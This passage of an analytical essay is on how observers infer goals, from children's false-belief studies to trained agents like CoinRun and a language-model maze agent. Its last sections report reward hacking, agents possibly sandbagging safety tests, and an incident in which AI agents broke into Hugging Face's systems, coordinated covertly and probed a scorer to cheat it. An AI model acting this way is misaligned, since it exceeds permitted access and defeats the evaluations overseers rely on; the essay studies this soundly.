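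| What happened | Counterfactual question | Correct answer | Usual answer at 7 to 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sweets were on the upper shelf and the girl came | Where would they be if the boy had come instead? | The boy's room | The boy's room |
| The sweets were on the upper shelf and the boy came | Where would they be if the girl had come instead? | The upper shelf | The girl's room |

To answer the harder question, a child has to imagine that someone else came but that the sweets were still on the upper shelf. Most children did not answer correctly until about age 14.

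Leahy, Rafetseder and Perner (2017) then changed the stories so that the mother mistook one child for the other, which let them also ask where she thought the sweets were. In the easy story the girl wore her brother's jacket, and in the hard one the boy stooped. Perner and colleagues report that children answered the belief question the same way as the counterfactual one, so in the hard story they tended to say that the mother thought the sweets were in the girl's room. Rafetseder and colleagues published a further comparison of the two kinds of question in 2020.

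The shared error is better evidence than the link between the bead game and the false-belief test, because it suggests that children reach both answers in the same way. It also counts against the idea that children answer by imagining themselves as the mother. She knows she put the sweets on the upper shelf and that her daughter can't reach it, so a child who imagined being her should get the right answer.

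But a child could make the same error by attributing a belief to the mother and then working out what follows from it. In both versions of the hard story, the child has to reason from the false premise that the girl came. The question is also only about where the sweets are, so she can answer it without considering whether sweets are good or why anyone wants them. The findings support the idea that children reason from a false supposition, but they do not test whether the supposition has to include something good.

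### Helping someone who tries the wrong box

David Buttelmann, Malinda Carpenter and Michael Tomasello reported evidence in 2009 that children can understand false beliefs at 18 months, which would mean they don't spend several years as pure teleologists. An adult played with a toy caterpillar and put it in one of two boxes. In the false-belief condition, he left and an experimenter secretly moved the toy to the other box. In the true-belief condition, he watched the move. The adult then tried to open the empty, locked box, and the child could help.

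In the false-belief condition, children tended to fetch the toy from the other box, while in the true-belief condition they tended to help the man open the empty one. Buttelmann and colleagues inferred that the children had used his belief to identify his goal. If he thought the toy was in the box he was trying to open, he was probably looking for the toy, but if he knew it wasn't there, he must have had some other reason to open that box.

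In *Helping as an early indicator of a theory of mind* (2018), Priewasser, Rafetseder and colleagues suggested a simpler explanation. In the false-belief condition, the adult has to interrupt her play to fetch her keys, and moving the toy in secret suggests either that it is hers or that this is a game of hide-and-seek. Children may therefore expect her to want the toy when she returns, whichever box she tries. In the true-belief condition, she just watches someone else handle the toy, so she may seem to have lost interest in it.

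To test this, the researchers added a third box, which had never held the toy. The adult returned with a false belief about where the toy was, but tried to open the third box. If children relied on her belief to work out her goal, they should have concluded that she wanted something other than the toy.

| Study and condition | Children who went to the box with the toy | Children who went to the box the adult was trying |
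|---|---|---|
| Buttelmann and colleagues, false belief | 28 | 9 |
| Buttelmann and colleagues, true belief | 7 | 30 |
| Priewasser and colleagues, two boxes, false belief | 13 | 1 |
| Priewasser and colleagues, two boxes, true belief | 8 | 6 |
| Priewasser and colleagues, third box, false belief | 18 | 6 |

Most children still fetched the toy. The data were about 1,300 times more likely if children had no preference than if they behaved as in Buttelmann's true-belief condition. They were about 18 times more likely if children behaved as in his false-belief condition than if they had no preference.

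The evidence has weaknesses. In the true-belief condition, Priewasser and colleagues did not reproduce the original preference for the empty box, and most children seemed unsure what the adult wanted them to do. In the three-box study, 53 per cent of the children chose the centre box, although the researchers had varied which box was there. The conclusion about the third box still held when the researchers excluded those children.

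Jacob raises several objections in *Can teleology explain why very young children help a mistaken agent?*, a post on the Cognition and Culture website. He doubts that a child could see that the experimenter was playing a trick without understanding that it would give the adult a false belief. He also argues that pure teleologists should be mystified when the adult tries an empty box, because no fact gives her a reason to open it. The toy's location gives the child a reason to help, but teleology was supposed to explain how the child understands the adult's action.

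He also denies that the third box tests Buttelmann's interpretation. In the original true-belief condition, the adult had used the box he later tried to open, so he might have had another reason to open it. The adult in the new condition had not used the third box, so a child who understood that she had a false belief might be baffled by what she was doing, remember that the adult wanted her toy, and fetch it.

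Priewasser, Rafetseder and Perner replied in the comments that children enjoy hide-and-seek without understanding that the seeker has a false belief. Once a child assumes the adult wants her toy, going to an empty box is a mistake simply because the toy isn't there. They added that if children can tell from the adult's earlier play that she wants the toy, their helping no longer shows that they understand her belief.

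This last point seems right, and Jacob's explanation of the third box relies on the same earlier cues. The study therefore weakens the case that these children understand false beliefs. It gives less support to the reason-based account, because the child could have learned what the adult wanted from how eagerly she played, without thinking it good for the adult to have the toy. But it shows that an observer can use an agent's earlier behaviour to identify a goal that her present action would not serve.

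Other work also suggests that young children's success on such tests has limits. Oktay-Gür, Schulz and Rakoczy gave two-year-olds interactive false-belief tasks and found that the children did well only when the tasks did not require understanding that a person may know a thing under one description but not under another.

### How adults explain actions

Peters holds that adults explain actions mainly by mental states. He used the example of the woman running for a train to argue that short explanations rest on an unstated belief, and he makes the same argument about desires. "To make more money" is a good answer to why a woman works seven days a week, but it sounds odd to add "but she doesn't want to make more money".

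But whether the longer answer is odd depends on what "want" means. If it only means that making money is her goal, the answer states her goal and then denies it. If it means that money appeals to her, the answer can make sense. She may have no interest in money and work every day because she has to pay off her father's debts. The debts would then explain her action better than a desire would.

Peters also relies on research by Bertram Malle and colleagues, who collected over 6,000 explanations from more than 700 people. On average, 80 per cent of people's explanations of their own actions and 60 per cent of their explanations of other people's actions gave the agent's reasons. Malle's group treats these reasons as beliefs and desires. But people more often said something like "Jane called her husband because she was late" than "because she thought she was late". The first explanation mentions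 only a fact, so it supports Peters only if the speaker has silently attributed a belief to Jane.

Peters again relies on the oddness of adding "but she didn't believe it", though he observes in a footnote that "but she didn't know it" would be odd too. This fits the reason-based account, which holds that a fact can be Jane's own reason only if she is aware of it. Since knowing something involves believing it, denying that she believed she was late also denies that she knew.

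Malle's group found that people give reasons more often when explaining their own actions than when explaining someone else's, and that the reasons they give for others' actions mention desires more often. Peters argues that these differences shouldn't arise if reasons are public facts that anyone can see. Observers who knew the agent well did not give more reasons, but those trying to make the agent look good did. Peters concedes that the differences count against pure teleology but do not rule out teleology-in-perspective.

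Perner and his colleagues have more trouble accommodating the remaining 40 per cent of explanations of other people's actions. Many are like "He's too lazy", which explains why John didn't vote without mentioning a goal or anything good. Such explanations may answer a different question, since someone can know what John did instead of voting and still wonder why he didn't make the effort. Even so, they make it less likely that adults explain actions mainly by good reasons, though they don't show whether adults who identify a goal need to see something good in it.

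### Pointless goals in play

In play, people choose goals that seem useless and pursue them efficiently. In *Not Playing by the Rules*, Chu and Schulz (2023) asked 38 children aged four and five to fetch either pencils or stickers, once to help an experimenter and once as part of a game. Some pencils were in a cup within easy reach, and others were high on a wall. The stickers were in a box at the centre of a spiral marked on the floor, which the children could walk straight across.

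Of the 38 children, 31 took the easy way when they were helping, but 25 made the task harder for themselves when they were playing. Even then, they did not act at random. All 13 who chose a pencil on the wall during play reached straight up for it, and of the 12 who did not go straight to the stickers, 11 kept to the spiral. One child went round five times, at one point putting the stickers back so that she could go round again.

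In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) uses the term "conditional rationality" for pursuing a goal efficiently, however arbitrary the goal is. His examples of adults doing this come from the Guinness Book of World Records. One man had visited 46,495 pubs by 2014, and another cleaned three office windows in 9.14 seconds.

A value-free account can handle such goals easily. Jumping for a pencil on the wall is inefficient if a child wants any pencil, but efficient if she wants that one. An observer using inverse planning can assign a high reward to getting a pencil from the wall, or to following the spiral, and predict what the child will do next without knowing why she chose that goal.

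Gershman also proposes a way to explain the choice of goal without assuming that the outcome is good in itself. In his model, an agent prefers goals that it expects to turn out better than its present estimate. The pull of a goal, *U*, is

U = V − V̂

where *V* is the value the agent would actually get by pursuing the goal and V̂ is its current estimate of that value. Suppose success is worth 1 and there is no cost for delay. A child who thinks she has a 0.4 chance of reaching a pencil on the wall, when her real chance is 0.7, has a pull of 0.3 towards trying. The pencil in the cup has no pull, because she is certain to get it and knows this. Once she has learned how well she can jump, the pencil on the wall loses its pull too. Gershman has not yet worked the idea out as a practical algorithm or tested whether it predicts people's choices of goals.

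Perner and colleagues can answer that play is fun, which they count as something good about an action. Gershman himself remarks that jumping is fun. This reply seems fair, and most people watching a child on the spiral would think of it. But the fun comes from following the spiral, and the outcome of having the stickers may matter very little, as it apparently did to the child who put them back.

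If the account allows this, nearly any outcome could be a goal, because people can enjoy trying to do nearly anything. An observer who knows that a child is having fun still doesn't know whether she is trying to reach the stickers, stay on the line or go round five times. To find out, he has to see what she corrects when she goes wrong and which outcome her movements achieve efficiently.

Efficiency can also be a poor guide to an agent's goal until the observer realises that the agent is playing. In another experiment by Chu and Schulz, 24 children aged three to six saw pairs of characters doing the same task, one efficiently and one wastefully. When the experimenter asked which was playing, 14 children chose the wasteful character all three times and 9 did so twice. The result is only suggestive, because the children had to choose one of the two characters and the wasteful actions were more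 eye-catching. Still, children may treat waste as a sign that the agent cares about something besides the obvious goal.

### Whether the observer still has to see something good

The reason-based account could require the observer to find something that would be good about 41 °C if Ada's beliefs were true. For example, she might believe that the heat will cure her cough. This would explain why she wants the room so hot, and the observer could test the explanation by seeing whether she stops keeping it that hot once she learns that heat makes coughs worse. Finding this reason would count as seeing the appeal of her goal, even if he knew that the heat was useless.

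Alternatively, the account could require only that the observer suppose 41 °C is worth having, without specifying what would be good about it. The account would then cover every case, but the observer could suppose the same about any temperature the neighbours had set on their cooling system. Seeing a goal as good would then add nothing to identifying it as the goal.

If fully understanding a goal requires seeing what is, or would be, good about it, then observers can identify goals they don't fully understand. Anscombe's listener knows that the man wants a saucer of mud and could predict that he would take one if she offered it, but she can't make sense of his wanting it. Perner and colleagues say that an outcome with nothing good about it "cannot be an intelligible goal". They can keep this claim if "intelligible" means that an observer can make sense of the goal. But the mud and the children's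 games count against the stronger claim that an observer must see something good in an outcome to recognise it as the goal.

A theorist who rejects even the weaker claim could say that the listener is only surprised, because people rarely want mud. An experiment could separate surprise from a failure to see anything good. Adults could watch agents use equally varied and efficient means to pursue three kinds of outcome: common and useful, rare but plainly useful, and rare and pointless. They would predict each agent's next action and then ask one question about it. If surprise explains the listener's reaction, they should ask "What is that outcome for?" about equally often in both rare cases. If they ask this mainly about the pointless outcome, despite predicting all three agents equally well, that would suggest that people look for something good in a goal after they have identified it.

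## Testing an artificial agent's goal by varying its situation

An observer can test what goal an artificial agent is pursuing without seeing anything good in that goal, for example with Powers's test or inverse planning. With software, he can also run experiments that would be impossible with Ada, such as running the same agent a thousand times from the same starting point and moving one object between runs.

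People who build agents often need such tests. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards for some of the results, and adjusts itself to collect more. Its builders decide what to reward, but several outcomes may coincide with the reward during training, and the agent may learn to pursue any of them.

### Working back from behaviour to a reward

A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a policy is a rule that selects an action for each situation. Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and produces a policy that earns a lot of reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers, from an agent's behaviour, a reward function that would account for it.

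Any behaviour is consistent with more than one reward function. For example, doubling every reward does not change which action is best, but this ambiguity is harmless because the agent's preferences stay in the same order. A more serious ambiguity arises when two reward functions favour the same actions in every situation the observer has seen, as the goals of a cool room and a reading of 20 °C did over Ada's four days. In principle, the observer can remove this second ambiguity by watching an agent that always acts optimally in a wide enough range of situations.

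Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, identified an ambiguity that can remain however many situations he sees. People make systematic mistakes, so anyone inferring what a person wants must also infer how she gets from wants to actions. Armstrong and Mindermann call this the planner. Given a reward function *R*, a planner *p* produces a policy π:

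p(R) = π

The observer sees only the agent's policy, π. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, such as one that produces the same policy whatever the reward is. So without an assumption about the planner, behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function.

One cooling system, for example, opens a vent when it is cooler outside than inside and runs its compressor when it is hotter outside. This policy can be interpreted in at least three ways.

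| Reading | Reward for the action the policy selects | Reward for the other action | How the system chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with reward R | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the higher reward |
| Anti-rational, with reward −R | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lower reward |
| No preferences | 0 | 0 | Follows the policy regardless of reward |

All three readings predict the same behaviour in any weather. More ordinary goals can also be reinterpreted this way. The system may want the room cool and be good at cooling it, or it may want the room hot and make the wrong decision every time.

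Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simplicity doesn't rule out the last idea, although most people would reject it as needlessly complicated. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies both the planner and the reward function. Turning a sensible reading into its opposite adds only two minus signs to that program, one for the planner and one for the reward.

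The readings in the table are about as simple as any reading can be. A program that specifies a planner and a reward function can also produce the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone, and each reading in the table adds very little to that minimum. A realistic account of a person is probably longer, because it has to include her biases. For example, seeing an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for things, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that the realistic account is longer, but they don't prove it. Their result also assumes a reasonable choice of programming language.

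They conclude that an observer needs some assumptions about planners or rewards that he can't learn from behaviour. One such assumption is Csibra and Gergely's assumption of efficiency, which would explain why people who watch Ada agree about what she wants. The assumption matters in practice because it affects what engineers would expect to happen if they corrected all the system's mistakes. If the system was already acting rationally, it would go on cooling the room, but if it wanted the room hot, it would start heating it.

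An observer may also have evidence from knowing how an agent was trained. Training strengthens whatever has earned reward, so anti-rational readings, in which a successfully trained agent is trying to avoid reward and failing, are unlikely. But if several outcomes accompanied the reward, knowing how the agent was trained doesn't show which one it is pursuing.

### The coin at the end of the level

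Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the classic demonstration of this problem in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained neural networks to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies. The agent earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so an agent that got the coin had also run to the right and reached the wall.

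The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents usually ignored it and ran to the end. They still got past the obstacles, so an observer couldn't blame a lack of skill. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its trainers rewarded.

The agents could still have been either running to the right or heading for the wall, so the researchers made a wall that the agents could pass through.

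| Situation | What the agent did | Possible goal that this counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall | Reached the coin and the wall | None |
| Coin somewhere else | Usually passed the coin and ran to the end | Getting the coin |
| End wall that the agent could pass through | Went through it and kept running right, all 114 times | Reaching the wall |

An agent that ignores coins will still run into some of them by accident. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often by counting how many coins an agent would have hit if the coins had been invisible. In a follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava, so its score may not reflect even a moderate interest in coins.

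Suppose an agent pursuing the coin would get it 90 per cent of the time and an agent ignoring it would get it 55.5 per cent of the time. Each coin the agent gets then multiplies the odds that it is pursuing coins by 0.9/0.555, or about 1.6. Each miss multiplies them by 0.1/0.445, or about 0.22, so one miss outweighs three successes. Going out of its way for a coin would be better evidence than getting one, because an agent that only runs right has no reason to turn back. The same paper describes an agent that did return for the coin, after continuing to learn in the new levels without rewards.

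When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels, agents pursued it much more reliably. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level learned to pursue coins anywhere. Varying the training levels changed which goal the agent acquired, rather than only revealing a goal it already had, as varying Ada's situation did. But a little variety is not always enough. Agents that Langosco and colleagues trained to find cheese in a maze kept using the cheese's usual location as a guide until its position in training varied over quite a large area.

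An agent of this type has two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. The researchers found that the critic assigned high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there, and its highest values to the moment just before the wall. The actor ran straight through the wall every time, so an observer who took the critic's estimate as the agent's goal would have wrongly expected it to stop there. This complicates finding a goal by looking for a reference value inside the system.

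Some agents also pursued a means as if it were the goal. In another game, agents needed keys to open chests, and only chests earned a reward. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key was a good policy. When keys instead outnumbered chests two to one, the agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests. Some even tried to reach the pictures of collected keys displayed in a corner of the screen. Unlike Ada, who stopped opening the window when it no longer served her purpose, these agents kept collecting keys they didn't need.

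The CoinRun agents did not follow the coin when it was moved, though an observer who relied on experience with people might have expected them to. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) builds the same expectation into a test of whether machines can infer goals. It adapts Woodward's experiment with infants, so the right answer is that the agent will follow an object to its new place, which is a sensible guess about a human hand.

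### A language-model agent and a useless key

The CoinRun agents could learn what to do only from rewards. A language-model agent can also receive its goal in words, so an observer can test whether it pursues the stated goal or something that often accompanied success in its training.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B text maps of small mazes and told it to move to a goal square one step at a time. They rotated and reflected the mazes and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes reliably affected its performance, so it wasn't just heading for a particular corner. Langosco and colleagues' agents had headed for the top right corner after training with the cheese always there.

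Some mazes contained a key that opened a door on the way to the goal. The language model solved all of these. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of 100 runs. Its wrong moves took it towards the key 75 per cent of the time. In mazes with two equally short paths to the goal and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with its instructions.

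These results fit an agent that mainly pursues the goal square but gives keys a little weight. It rarely made a detour for a key, but it tended to take one when it could do so without a detour. The evidence is modest. The 17 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing how often the agent would have crossed that square if it had been empty. The agent reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of the two-path mazes with a key and in 75.5 per cent of matching mazes without one, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

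Like a thermostat with a faulty sensor, an agent that misreads its map can seem to have a different goal. Arghal and colleagues tried to distinguish misreading from a different goal by training a second network, called a probe, to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. On average, 57.9 per cent of the agent's wrong moves would have been right if the reconstructed maze had been the real one.

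This suggests that many of the errors came from an inaccurate internal map of the maze and not from a different goal. But there were only four possible moves, so some wrong moves would have fitted an inaccurate map by chance. Overall, the agent's moves fitted the real maze better than the reconstructed one. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity to change the represented position of the agent or the goal, its choices changed only if they altered every layer of the network at once. The probe may therefore have found information that the model contains but doesn't use in that form.

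### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers which goal an agent has, while a measure of goal-directedness shows how well a particular goal predicts what the agent does. Langosco and colleagues used a measure of this kind, which Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed in 2018. It compares how probable a path through a maze is if the agent is heading for some square with how probable it is if the agent is following an arbitrary rule. The probability that the agent was heading for some square was 0.9999 for an agent that reliably went to the goal's old location, and about 0.07 for one that had memorised a single route and moved randomly when it started elsewhere. An observer can therefore have good evidence that an agent has a goal even when that goal isn't the one its trainers intended.

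MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, developed a more general measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness. In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. The observer supposes that the mouse wants cheese and considers models of it at every level of competence. Each model is as random as it can be while still getting the cheese that often. He picks the model that best predicts the mouse's choices and compares it with random guessing:

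score = average of [ln P(choice | model) − ln(1/n)]

Here *n* is the number of options and ln is the natural logarithm. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best model gives that choice a probability of 0.8. The average of the first term is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Subtracting ln 0.5, which is −0.69, gives a score of 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that chooses randomly scores 0.

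The score measures the strength of the evidence. If the mouse goes towards the cheese on 8 trials out of 10, its choices are about 7 times as likely under the 80 per cent model as under random guessing. If it does so on all 10, they are 1,024 times as likely under a model in which it always goes to the cheese as under random guessing. An outcome that the agent can't affect, such as a sea breeze cooling a room every afternoon, always scores 0, as it should.

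A goal that is easy to achieve gets a lower score, even if the agent always achieves it, because many policies would also achieve it. MacDermott and colleagues showed this in a small grid by enlarging the area that counted as the goal, which lowered the agent's score for that goal. The agent always went to the nearest part of the area, so it kept a higher score for the narrower goal of reaching those squares.

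A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it. The formula measures how much the cheese explains the mouse's choices, not whether the mouse wants it, so it cannot distinguish a rational agent with reward *R* from an anti-rational one with reward −*R*. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give a negative score to any agent that does worse than chance. This assumes that the agent is not anti-rational.

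The measure also does not reliably separate means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's choices affect an outcome only through some intermediate state, the agent must score at least as high for that state as for the outcome. Ada normally affects the thermometer only by changing the room's temperature, so she would score at least as high for the temperature as for the reading, even if she cared only about the reading. If a lamp she can see sometimes warms the thermometer, the proof no longer applies, and she can score higher for the reading.

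A low score may mean only that an agent is incompetent. In 2025, Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed a measure of goal-directedness for language models that allows for this. As *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes it, the researchers test the abilities a task requires, work out how well an agent with those abilities could do, and compare that with how well it does on the whole task. An agent that completes 60 per cent of tasks is doing all it can if its abilities allow 60 per cent, but not if they allow 90. Arghal and colleagues report that, on this measure, goal-directedness in language models was distinct from performance and carried over from one task to another.

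### Attributing intentions from a record of behaviour

An observer can calculate a maximum-entropy score only if he can run different policies in the agent's environment. *Intentional policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for an observer who has only a record of what the agent did. He first divides the situations into a manageable number of types, using descriptions such as "near the delivery area". He then counts how often the agent takes each action in each type of situation and records what happens next. The result is a policy graph, which shows what the agent tends to do and where this leads.

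Next, he lists the outcomes he thinks the agent may desire and uses the graph to estimate how committed it is to each one. He attributes an intention where the commitment passes a threshold he has chosen. He can then check how much of the behaviour these intentions explain and how often the agent fulfils them. A stricter threshold makes the intentions more reliable but leaves more of the behaviour unexplained. If too much is unexplained, he can add another possible desire to his list. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues have applied the method to agents in a cooperative cooking game and to recordings of human drivers.

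The method makes the observer's assumptions easy to see and revise, but it can't make up for a record with too little variation. In CoinRun's training levels, the agent reached the coin whenever it reached the end, so an observer would have to attribute to it both the intention to reach the coin and the intention to reach the end, or neither. Even a record with the coin in other places wouldn't help if the observer's descriptions left out the coin's position.

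### Whether goals are in the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because the result depends on how the observer defines the goal and models the agent. Some of their objections concern unusual cases. If the maze contains no cheese, for example, a mouse that wants cheese behaves no differently from one that wanders at random. If a black hole replaces the cheese, the mouse ends up there whichever way it goes. MacDermott and colleagues' measure scores such cases 0. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so every behaviour is equally directed at the goal.

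This objection seems weak. If a score measures evidence, a mouse that reaches a black hole whatever it does should score 0, because its behaviour is no evidence for the goal.

Their objection about the grain of description is stronger. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or any food. An observer can always add detail to a description of the goal, and the behaviour seen so far may fit both versions. MacDermott and colleagues accept part of this point. If the observer lets the goal include the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score, because the observer can say the agent's goal is to do exactly what it does. Conversely, an observer who never thinks to measure the outcome an agent is pursuing may give it a misleadingly low score.

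Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system would establish what its goal is. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another network to identify each one's task from its internal settings, but it did no better than chance. They conclude that different systems can pursue the same goal in too many ways for a probe to recognise it. But their experiment used the networks' fixed settings, whereas Arghal and colleagues examined a model's activity while it was working and could roughly locate the goal square. Even so, finding the square's location in an agent's activity doesn't show that the agent is trying to get there.

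The goal that observers infer depends on which descriptions they compare. Some answers are still better than others, because observers don't control how the agent acts when the goals call for different actions. Someone had to think of the wall as a possible goal before anyone could test it. But once Langosco and colleagues had built a wall that the agent could pass through, whether it stopped there didn't depend on how they described its goal.

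Rajcic and Søgaard recommend watching agents in realistic simulations, particularly ones with other agents, where the agents' choices affect one another in ways that are very hard to calculate. This would give observers more varied behaviour to examine, but they would still have to decide what to look for.

### Goals that combine with new facts

All these measures start from behaviour in situations the observer has seen. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) describe goals as compositional, meaning they combine with one another and with knowledge about the world. This property should help the observer predict behaviour in new situations. For example, a woman who wants to run a marathon and avoid injury will lengthen her practice runs gradually. If she learns that stretching prevents injuries, she will start to stretch, although she has never done it before.

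Behaviours don't combine the way goals do. In one of Abel and Ho's examples, a rat that wants a big cheese and a small blue one curves to one side to collect both, while a rat that wants the big cheese and a small pink one curves to the other. Averaging these two paths gives a straight line to the big cheese that misses both small ones. A rat that wants all three has to take a new path past all three cheeses. An observer who had inferred the goals could predict this path, but one who knew only the two original paths couldn't.

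Psychologists use a similar idea to tell goals from habits. They make a previously rewarding outcome unrewarding, for example by moving the water in a maze. If a rat then stops going to the old place after very little training, they take this as evidence that it had been going there for the water.

One could test the language-model agent by adding to its instructions that picking up the key locks the exit. If it had been collecting keys because it took them to be useful, it should now avoid them without further training. If it kept picking them up as often as before, collecting keys would look more like a habit.

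Combining well doesn't show how an agent represents its goal. Abel and Ho point out that eating out less and cooking at home more can have much the same result in practice, although it's easier to plan a meal at home than to plan not to visit restaurants. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that an agent may not represent its goal at all. They cite research in which mice seemed to track their progress through a task without needing to represent its end point.

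Some goals also don't fit the kind of reward function that inverse reinforcement learning usually looks for. Abel and Ho describe a proof that no reward function that depends only on the current state can express every way of dividing policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. For example, suppose the neighbours want their two bedroom vents to match, both open or both shut. Their system sets one vent and then the other, and earns a separate reward for each. If the first vent is open, opening the second must earn more than shutting it, but if the first is shut, shutting the second must earn more. No pair of rewards for the second vent can satisfy both conditions.

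The problem disappears if the description of the second vent's situation includes the first vent's position. An observer who left this out might watch the system for months and wrongly conclude that it had no preference about vents.

### Ruling out goals within a range of situations

Moving the coin gave good evidence that the CoinRun agents weren't pursuing it, but weaker evidence about what they were pursuing instead. Their behavior fits both a goal of running to the right and a goal of getting away from the left-hand edge, the same ambiguity as with Heider's particle. Separating these two goals would take a level in which they require different movements, and other possible goals would still remain.

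Ruling out a goal also requires assuming that the agent can recognise and reach the outcome, and that it is roughly efficient, since an anti-rational agent might pass the coin because it wanted the coin. If a key is out of the way, passing it shows only that the agent doesn't want it enough to make the detour.

The conclusion also applies only to situations like the ones in the test. The CoinRun agent went through the wall all 114 times. By a standard calculation, an observer can be 95 per cent confident that it would stop at fewer than about 2.6 per cent of such walls, but only in levels generated in the same way. Arghal and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Alexis Bellot and colleagues that changes of situation and mismatches between the world and the agent's picture of it limit how far anyone can infer the agent's goals from its behaviour.

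A capable agent might also behave differently because it is being tested. Arghal and colleagues warn that a system with goals its developers don't want could behave as the developers wish, or deliberately fail a safety test, when this served those goals. The observer therefore also has to vary whether the agent can tell it is being tested, which may be much harder than changing the position of a coin.

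## Whether an artificial agent's goals can be read as reasons

An observer who watches Ada can ask what is good about a cool room, and he could try the same with a program.

Looking for an appealing outcome can help an observer predict an artificial agent whether or not the agent acts for reasons. Suppose a cover hides the dial on the neighbours' cooling system, and a visitor guesses that it is set to about 20 °C rather than 41 because the residents would find 20 pleasant. His guess is sensible, and he can make it without thinking that the system has any reason of its own to cool the room.

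### When an appealing outcome is a good guess

The visitor's guess works because people chose the setting, and training can similarly link an artificial agent's behaviour to people's judgements. A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of human writing. Developers may then train it further on people's judgements of its answers, as the philosopher Patrick Butlin describes in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Croatian Journal of Philosophy, 2022). If Ada asks such a model to choose a restaurant for a friend who has just had a knee operation, an observer can expect it to avoid places with stairs just by thinking about what would be good for the friend.

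The appeal of an outcome is a less reliable guide to an agent's goal when training rewards a score that stands in for what people want. Suppose a developer wants working software and rewards a model whenever its code passes a set of tests. The model may learn to write code that passes the tests and does nothing else. An observer who inferred the model's goal from what people would want from the code would wrongly expect it to work. He can still use an outcome's appeal as a prior, but he should hold it less firmly if he knows the agent was trained on such a score.

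### What the agents at Hugging Face were after

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Each agent was supposed to attack a practice program through one specified flaw and bring back a code as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were impossible because the specified flaw did not allow the attack.

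*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated on a message board without permission, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Two of the investigators are staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the third is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

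Wijk and colleagues judged that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Stealing the answers is the more obvious motive, and probably the one a student would have for breaking into a teacher's office, but many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so they had little reason to look for a solution. They could also work out the code without doing the task. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says that the agents developed a general way to cheat within four hours. The attack began in earnest on 11 July, more than two days after the first message on the board.

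They needed more than a working code because they expected the scorer to read the record of each run and reject a code an agent had obtained in the wrong way. To get past such a check, they needed to know how it worked.

This evidence can overturn the obvious guess, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an observer initially assigns a probability of 0.9 to the agent wanting answers and 0.1 to it wanting to understand the scorer. He then learns that it could already work out its code when it joined the attack. Let the probability of joining be 0.05 under the first goal and 0.6 under the second. Multiplying each goal's initial probability by its probability of joining gives 0.045 and 0.06, so the probability of the second goal rises to about 0.57.

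Wijk and colleagues also had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label every motive they found.

| Apparent motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
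| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the AI agents had to choose one main motive for each agent, they chose understanding or gaining access to the scorer for about 60 per cent of the agents and finding solutions or records for about 30 per cent. These motives are hard to separate because a record of an earlier run might contain a solution or show how the scorer had treated it. An agent looking for such records would act in much the same way whether it wanted a solution or information about the scorer, just as Ada acted in the same way for either goal when a cool room and a reading of 20 °C always came together.

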